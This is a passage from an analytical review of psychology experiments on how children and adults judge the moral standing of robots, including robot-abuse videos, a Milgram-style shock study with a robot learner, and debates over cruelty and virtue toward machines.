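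Dev and colleagues combined their questions into scores for likeability, human likeness and social function (how willing people were to let the robot cook, clean or care for their family). Across the last three studies pooled together, when likeability rose by one standard deviation, offers rose by 0.34 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for each of the other two scores. Each effect holds the other scores constant, so likeability mattered even among robots that people found equally humanlike.

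However, the likeability score includes wanting to touch and have the robot, so it partly measures desire for a product. Likeability also doesn't explain why Sophia received the most money in the earlier study. Perhaps students offered Sophia money because it looks human, while differences in personal taste explained more of how each student divided money among the other robots.

How much the students liked a robot had little to do with its engineering. They most liked Aibo, a robotic dog, and Miko 2, a small robot for children. Da Vinci, a surgical system that costs far more than either, was among the robots they liked least, though they judged it from a photograph and may not have known what it does. Neither research team asked the students how expensive or advanced they thought the robots were, so we can't tell from the offers whether either belief affected how much students offered.

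Gifts to a robot are also hard to interpret, because a robot has no use for money. Maalouly and colleagues addressed this by having a person, an android called Telenoid or a plain loudspeaker represent future generations of humans. Younger and older adults played a dictator game with one of the three, talked with it, and played again. They gave more after the conversation, but the amounts did not differ significantly between the person, the android and the loudspeaker. However, participants were supposed to think of future people, so the machine in front of them may not have mattered.

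### The same robot in the eyes of children and adults

In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) told 116 children aged 4 to 13 about a boy who pushes someone called Drew to the ground and calls Drew a mean name. Depending on the group, Drew was another boy, a humanoid robot or a toy bear. The researchers also asked 156 adults in the United States the same questions about the same events. All answers are on a scale from 0 to 3.

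| | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children: agency | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Children: experience | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Children: how much it hurt Drew | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Adults: agency | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Adults: experience | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Adults: how much it hurt Drew | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The children distinguished much less between the robot and the boy than the adults did. They thought the attacker deserved about as much punishment for mistreating the robot (2.43) as for mistreating the boy (2.58), and much less for mistreating the toy bear (1.56). Their answers about pain are harder to interpret, because even the bear scored 2.04. Some children may have been playing along with the story, as they would with a cartoon.

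The adults thought the robot was far more capable of planning and self-control than the bear, but no easier to hurt. This comparison separates agency from experience unusually well, because the robot and the bear differed greatly in perceived agency and hardly at all in perceived experience.

Adults thought the robot and the toy bear suffered equally little, but the robot's sophistication may have affected their views on punishment. They thought the attacker deserved 0.37 points less punishment for mistreating the robot than for mistreating the boy, and 0.93 points less for mistreating the bear. Price could explain why they took the offence against the robot more seriously than the one against the bear, since a robot costs more to repair. Agency could also explain it, because an insult seems worse if its target can understand it.

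The adults in the video studies may seem more sympathetic partly because the researchers asked them different questions. An adult who believes that machines can't feel will say that a push didn't hurt a robot, but might still feel angry when a man hits Atlas with a hockey stick, or agree that Atlas deserves protection. Real footage is also likely to produce stronger feelings than a short story about a push.

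Adults surveyed by Ladak and colleagues gave the humanoid robot Sophia more moral concern than the Roomba, whereas the children who judged Nao and the Roomba made no clear distinction. Age may explain this, but the questions also differed. Children learn early that hitting and yelling are wrong, and they can apply that rule to a vacuum cleaner without deciding how much the vacuum cleaner matters. The adults had to rate how much moral concern each machine deserved, which encourages ranking one above another.

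## How knowing that a thing is a machine limits concern for it

Children credit robots with much more feeling than adults do, probably partly because adults are surer of what a robot is. If so, a robot's price or abilities may add little to its perceived moral status, because people still recognise it as a machine. Bartneck and Hu give the example of Aibo, a robotic dog that people switch off when it bores them, although nobody would accept similar behaviour towards a real dog.

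Knowing that a thing is a machine could limit concern for it in two ways. People may see no signs of life in it, and so not hesitate to harm it. Or they may see signs of life, and even feel sorry for it, but overrule the feeling because they know it is a machine. Engineers could raise concern in the first case by building a more lifelike robot, but in the second case this may only add signs of life that people overrule. Discomfort can help distinguish the two cases, since someone who sees nothing alive in a robot should be able to harm it calmly.

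### Electric shocks for a robot

In Milgram's obedience experiments, the experimenter ordered participants to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after each mistake in a memory task. The learner was an actor who received no shocks but pretended to be in increasing pain and eventually begged to stop. Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues repeated the experiment with a robot as the learner in *Robot Abuse* (2005), and Bartneck and Hu later described the robot version in more detail.

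Twenty students and employees of the technical university in Eindhoven each sat facing a Lego robot connected by cables to a console. The experimenter said the robot had a new emotional learning algorithm that was sensitive to electricity. Participants had to teach it 20 word combinations and give it a shock after every mistake, 15 volts stronger each time, even if the robot refused to continue. As the voltage rose, the robot shook its arms harder and said things like "Please, please stop" in a synthesized voice. If participants wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to go on.

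All 20 participants gave the maximum shock of 450 volts. In the version of Milgram's experiment that the researchers copied, where the learner sat close to the participant, 40% went that far and the average last shock was 315 volts.

Bartneck and Hu write that participants showed compassion for the robot, but that the experimenter's urging was always enough to keep them going. This suggests that people felt compassion and overrode it, but the researchers do not say how many participants showed compassion or needed urging. Participants also had reasons to continue that would have applied to any learner: the shocks were supposed to help it learn, and the experimenter had told them in advance to ignore refusals. One of the robot's pleas, "My circuits cannot handle the voltage", must also have reminded them that it was a machine.

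Everyone reached the maximum voltage, so the experiment has a ceiling effect. Bartneck and Hu suspected that participants would have gone further if they could, which is why they turned to the hammer experiment. The ceiling doesn't weaken the contrast with Milgram's participants, but it would make the method a poor test of price or sophistication. If everyone also gave 450 volts to a robot that cost a hundred times as much, nobody could tell from the voltage whether they cared more about it.

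The comparison with Milgram is also weak because obedience depends heavily on the setting, as later experiments show. His participants were Americans in the 1960s, and obedience ranged from 0% to 100% across his 30 or so versions of the experiment.

| Learner | Gave every shock |
|---|---|
| Robot, Eindhoven | 100% |
| Human, Milgram's comparison condition | 40% |
| Human, recent Polish study | 90% |
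| Virtual human, seen and heard | 74% |
| Virtual human, contact by text | 100% |

The Polish figure comes from a Science in Poland report on an experiment in which either a robot or a professor gave the orders. Two people in each group refused to finish. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) also describes the usual level of obedience in such studies as "shockingly high". If 90% of people today would obey with a human learner, the 100% who obeyed with a robot learner is hardly different. But the Polish participants had only ten buttons to press, while the Eindhoven participants needed 30 steps to reach 450 volts, so many of the Poles might have refused if the experiment had gone on longer.

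In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) used a computer-generated woman as the learner, and participants knew that she wasn't real. According to *Virtual Reality for Research in Social Neuroscience*, six of the 23 people who could see and hear her withdrew, but none of the 11 who communicated with her by text did. The groups are small, so this difference could be due to chance. Still, six people stopped giving shocks to a character they knew wasn't real, so knowing this does not always keep people from responding to what they see and hear.

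### What children learn about robots

Reinecke and colleagues studied how views of robots change with age, questioning 415 children in three experiments and 156 adults in another. Two of the experiments with children, covering ages 5 to 10, show when the difference between children and adults develops.

In one study, 148 children said whether attacks on a boy, a robot and a toy bear were okay. The researchers thought this tested moral standing better than asking whether the attacks hurt, since someone can believe that a thing suffers without caring. On average, the children rated attacking the robot 0.31 points less wrong than attacking the boy, and attacking the bear 1.14 points less wrong.

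Older children distinguished more sharply between the boy and the other two. The table shows how many points the gap grew with each year of age.

| Judgment | Gap between boy and robot | Gap between boy and toy bear |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.34 | – |
| Agency | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Wrongness of the attack | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Punishment deserved | 0.13 | 0.16 |

Between the ages of 5 and 10, the gap between children's ratings of the boy and the robot widened by about 1.7 points for the ability to feel, but only 0.5 points for how wrong it was to attack them. Children's belief that robots can feel seems to fade much faster than their objection to attacks on robots.

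The two changes may still be connected. For each extra point of experience that children attributed to a victim, they judged the attack 0.24 points more severely, compared with 0.13 for agency. At that rate, the change in attributed experience could account for most of the change in wrongness. But these figures combine answers about the boy, the robot and the bear, so they may partly reflect the fact that boys both feel more and matter more than toys. The gap in wrongness between the boy and the bear also widened at least as fast as the gap between the boy and the robot, so older children may be learning that people matter more than things in general, rather than something specific to machines.

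The robot in these experiments was a still cartoon, so the children had few signs of life to disregard. Kahn and colleagues (2012) used a real humanoid, Robovie, which protested when an experimenter locked it in a closet. Reinecke and colleagues note that 15-year-olds were less likely than 9- and 12-year-olds to see Robovie as having a mind and moral standing. Still, *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) reports that slightly more than half of the 15-year-olds thought it wrong to hurt Robovie by locking it away or eventually crushing it, but fewer than one in ten thought it wrong to own or sell it.

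Reinecke and colleagues also tested whether children would give up something for a robot. They gave 151 children four tokens for each of four recipients: a boy, a robot, a toy bear and a rock. Children could give tokens away or keep them to get a prize. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the only significant differences were that children gave less to the rock than to the boy or the robot. They did not give the robot significantly less than the boy or significantly more than the bear.

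With each year of age, gifts to the robot fell by about 0.12 tokens relative to gifts to the boy, a barely significant decline. Gifts to the bear fell by about the same amount (0.13), and gifts to the rock fell by more (0.21). Children gave more to recipients they thought had more of a mind, but only by about a tenth of a token per point. They also chose in front of an experimenter, which may have made them more generous. Since some children gave tokens to the rock, a gift was not always a sign of moral concern.

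### Feeling hurt and denying any wrong

Adults' written answers reveal more about how people reason when a robot does show signs of life. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) and the 2026 paper by Yang and colleagues both quote people who watched videos of robot abuse. The two papers almost certainly use the same 201 people. Both report 107 men and 93 women, an average age of 43.60, and the same results for anger and perceived humanness, and they share several quotations. Yang and colleagues cite the 2025 paper as earlier research that agrees with theirs, but the two should count as one study.

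Some viewers reported no conflict. When asked what went through their mind as a person tore the legs off the spider-like robot, one wrote, "Nothing, its a robot." Another thought there was "no moral involvement, this is simply a machine". Several were curious about how many legs the robot could lose and still move. These viewers seem to have seen no reason for concern, although they may have dismissed a brief feeling before writing.

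Others described overruling a feeling. One judged the treatment of the spider morally acceptable but added, "I still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain." Another "did irrationally feel bad for it" and compared the scene to torturing a spider or crab for amusement. A viewer of one of the kicking videos wrote, "It seemed cruel, although it is still a machine, without feelings." These people saw something like suffering, and the feeling remained even though what they knew about robots changed their judgment.

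Knowing that the robot was a machine did not always prevent concern for it. One viewer of the two-legged robot thought abusing it was wrong because "it seems so life-like", while others accepted that it had no consciousness but still condemned the abuse. At the other extreme, one person argued that a toaster is "still a toaster" even if it looks human.

*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* doesn't report how many people gave each kind of answer, so the most common kind is unknown. The questions may also have encouraged viewers to correct themselves. After describing their first reaction, viewers had to say whether the treatment was morally acceptable and how they would react if the victim were an animal, which would make almost anyone think about the difference between animals and machines. The paper is also inconsistent about which robot people saw, calling the same machine a humanoid in one place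 and four-legged in another, so its finer contrasts between robots are unreliable.

### Robots that nobody could tell from a human

One viewer in Yang's study wanted legal protection for robots sophisticated enough to reach "a certain amount of processing, artificial emotions, or stored memories". *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) tested in six studies how people would react to robots indistinguishable from humans.

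In the second study, 301 people judged an employee of a pharmacy. Some saw a photograph of a woman. Others saw the same photograph but read that it showed an advanced humanoid robot, and a third group saw Erica, an existing robot. Average ratings, on scales from 0 to 10, were:

| | Existing robot | Perfectly humanlike robot | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has consciousness and a soul | 0.90 | 1.68 | 8.60 |
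| Comfort with shopping there | 3.92 | 5.35 | 9.11 |

Looking perfectly human closed about a quarter of the gap in comfort between Erica and the woman, but only a tenth of the gap in consciousness and soul. A more explicit description made little difference. In the third study, 201 people read about either a human or a robot "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way". They rated the robot 1.72 and the human 7.01 for qualities such as consciousness and empathy. The robot scored only 0.95 for being a living organism, and people who thought it less biological also tended to rate it lower on the other qualities.

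The fifth study comes closest to isolating the effect of knowledge. Some participants rated the service they expected from an employee they believed was human, then learned that the employee was a robot and rated it again. Their second ratings averaged 5.53, close to the 5.67 from people who had known about the robot from the start. People who believed throughout that the employee was human gave an average of 6.44. Nothing visible had changed, so what people knew must have lowered the rating, although some may have resented the deception. The ratings also measure expected service, which is different from how much people think the robot matters.

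The researchers interpret such results as prejudice in favour of one's own species. Participants could also have a more respectable reason, since the descriptions emphasised that the robots looked human and could pass as human in conversation, and it is consistent to believe that a perfect imitation of a conscious person is not itself conscious. Whichever explanation is right, people denied that these robots had minds despite almost every outward sign of one.

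Only the sixth study measured moral concern directly. Its 519 participants watched a video of a supposedly humanlike robot and read that such robots were physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. One group read nothing more. Another read that the robots die when their parts eventually wear out. A third read that people send the robots into radioactive mines too dangerous for humans, where radiation kills them prematurely. All ratings were out of 100.

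| | No further information | Natural wear | Hazardous work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral concern | 51.14 | 49.49 | 35.32 |
| Ability to understand harm | 47.21 | 48.58 | 40.05 |

The story about the mines lowered moral concern by almost 16 points, while the story about natural wear made no significant difference. The researchers argue that people deny the robots a mind to avoid feeling guilty about using them, much as meat eaters play down the minds of animals. But in their analysis, the robots' lower ratings for understanding harm account for only 4.17 points of the drop, about a quarter. Participants may also have reasoned that if the robots did not go into the mines, humans would have to. They could then accept sacrificing the robots without thinking the robots matter less, just as people can accept sending firefighters into danger.

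A score of 51 is also hard to call high or low, because the study had no human or ordinary robot for comparison.

These studies give little support to the hope that greater sophistication alone will close the gap. People may have to believe that a robot has a mind, as well as see it behave as if it had one, and the robot's job may lower their concern for it however advanced it is. The mining robots were as sophisticated as the others, and nothing in the story suggested they were cheaper.

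But people's beliefs about machine minds can change without any improvement in the machine. In the fourth study, 200 people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not, then saw a picture of Erica. Those who heard that machine consciousness was possible believed in it more (6.36 against 3.02 out of 10) and felt more comfortable with a shop that employed Erica (5.11 against 3.88). More of them directed a donation to the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots, but the difference (50% against 40%) could easily be due to chance. The researchers had described the society as promoting humanlike robots, so even a clear difference would have been weak evidence of moral concern.

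### Condemning abuse of a thing that cannot feel

Knowing that a robot is a machine may not stop people from condemning those who abuse it. Bartneck and Keijsers compared abuse of a robot with identical abuse of a human, using a spoof video by the special effects studio Corridor Digital. The studio had filmed people tormenting an actor, then replaced the actor with a computer-generated version of the humanoid robot Atlas. Participants watched either the original footage or the version with the robot. In the 14 short clips, the abuse ranged from insulting the victim to shooting at it.

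After each clip, participants rated the behaviour on a scale from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("required"). The average was 2.40 for the human victim and 2.53 for the robot, but the difference was not significant (p = .275). Both averages fall between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.10 to 0.36 for the difference, so people may be slightly more lenient about abuse of robots, but probably not by much.

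The analysis included 127 of the 166 participants. The researchers excluded those who had seen the video before or found it unrealistic. The excluded participants were generally less inclined to see human qualities in nonhuman things. With everyone included, the difference rose to 0.20 points and came closer to significance (p = .076).

Equal ratings don't necessarily mean equal concern for the victims. Atlas is obviously expensive, so people could have condemned shooting it as destruction of property and shooting the man as attempted murder. The man's rating is also suspiciously mild. He moved stiffly to imitate a robot, and 23 of the 34 people who found the clips unrealistic had watched the human version. Some of the remaining participants may still have suspected that he was acting, which would make abusing him seem less serious and bring the two ratings closer together.

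In two further clips, the victim fought back. Participants found this less acceptable from the robot (2.99) than from the human (3.74), mainly because the robot's response seemed more abusive. The similar ratings of the abuse itself might mean that participants saw the robot as humanlike, or that they condemned abuse whatever its target, as the philosopher Robert Sparrow's work suggests. Bartneck and Keijsers favour the first explanation because participants judged the same violence differently when the robot committed it.

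This inference is doubtful. The clips of fighting back varied who committed the violence, while the other 14 varied who suffered it. People can condemn bullying of any victim and still fear a violent robot more than a violent man. If participants had seen the robot as fully humanlike, they should also have allowed it to defend itself as a human may. Bartneck and Keijsers themselves suggest that people may want to protect robots from harm without giving them a right of self-defence, much as they do with animals.

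Sparrow holds that cruelty to a robot shows real vice even if the robot feels nothing, but kindness to a robot does not show real virtue, because a virtuous act requires a recipient that can feel. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh replied that virtue and vice should be symmetrical. He argued that if virtue takes practical wisdom, so does vice, since someone who wants to harm a robot has to know its weaknesses.

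Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether ordinary observers judge as Sparrow does. They wrote stories about people treating robots at ten levels, from very badly to very well. Each of 146 people in the United States read four stories from one level. They rated the human character's courage, justice, prudence and temperance on ten-point scales, and then how permissible the behaviour was.

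If people shared Sparrow's view, they would condemn cruelty more strongly than they praised equally strong kindness. Wang and colleagues found no sign of this. Averaged across all the virtue ratings, people in the worst stories scored about 3.1 and people in the best about 7.9, almost equally far from the midpoint of 5.5. They based their conclusion on a plot of perceived virtue against perceived permissibility, where the best-fitting curve was one they classed as symmetrical.

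However, the three questions they used to measure permissibility had a reliability of only 0.288, where researchers usually want at least 0.7, so answers to one question only weakly predicted answers to the others. The best-fitting curve was a cubic, which is symmetrical around its central point, but that point isn't necessarily where blame turns into praise. The virtue ratings don't have these problems, but they show equal praise and blame only if the best stories were as good as the worst were bad.

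The result also does not explain why people praise kindness to robots. They may think that the robot benefits, or they may take kindness to anything as evidence of a kind person. Wang and colleagues asked only about the human character, and none of their conditions replaced the robot with a person, an animal or an object such as a car. Someone who carefully restores an old car might also seem patient and prudent, even to people who do not think the car benefits.

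Many viewers in Yang's study were clearly judging the abuser's character. One called the kicking "a bad reflection on the people" who did it, and another thought that attacking things that cannot fight back was "a moral failing". This judgment doesn't require the robot to have feelings, which may be why people still make it when they know the robot is a machine. The robot doesn't have to be expensive or advanced either, as long as the attack looks like bullying. But some viewers were also concerned for the robot itself. One felt "awful for the robot" as well as ashamed of the human race.

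Concern for a robot is easier to see when there is no abuser to condemn. When Wang and Krumhuber's participants imagined an electromagnetic wave, rather than a person, threatening four robots, they were still especially protective of the one that kept people company.
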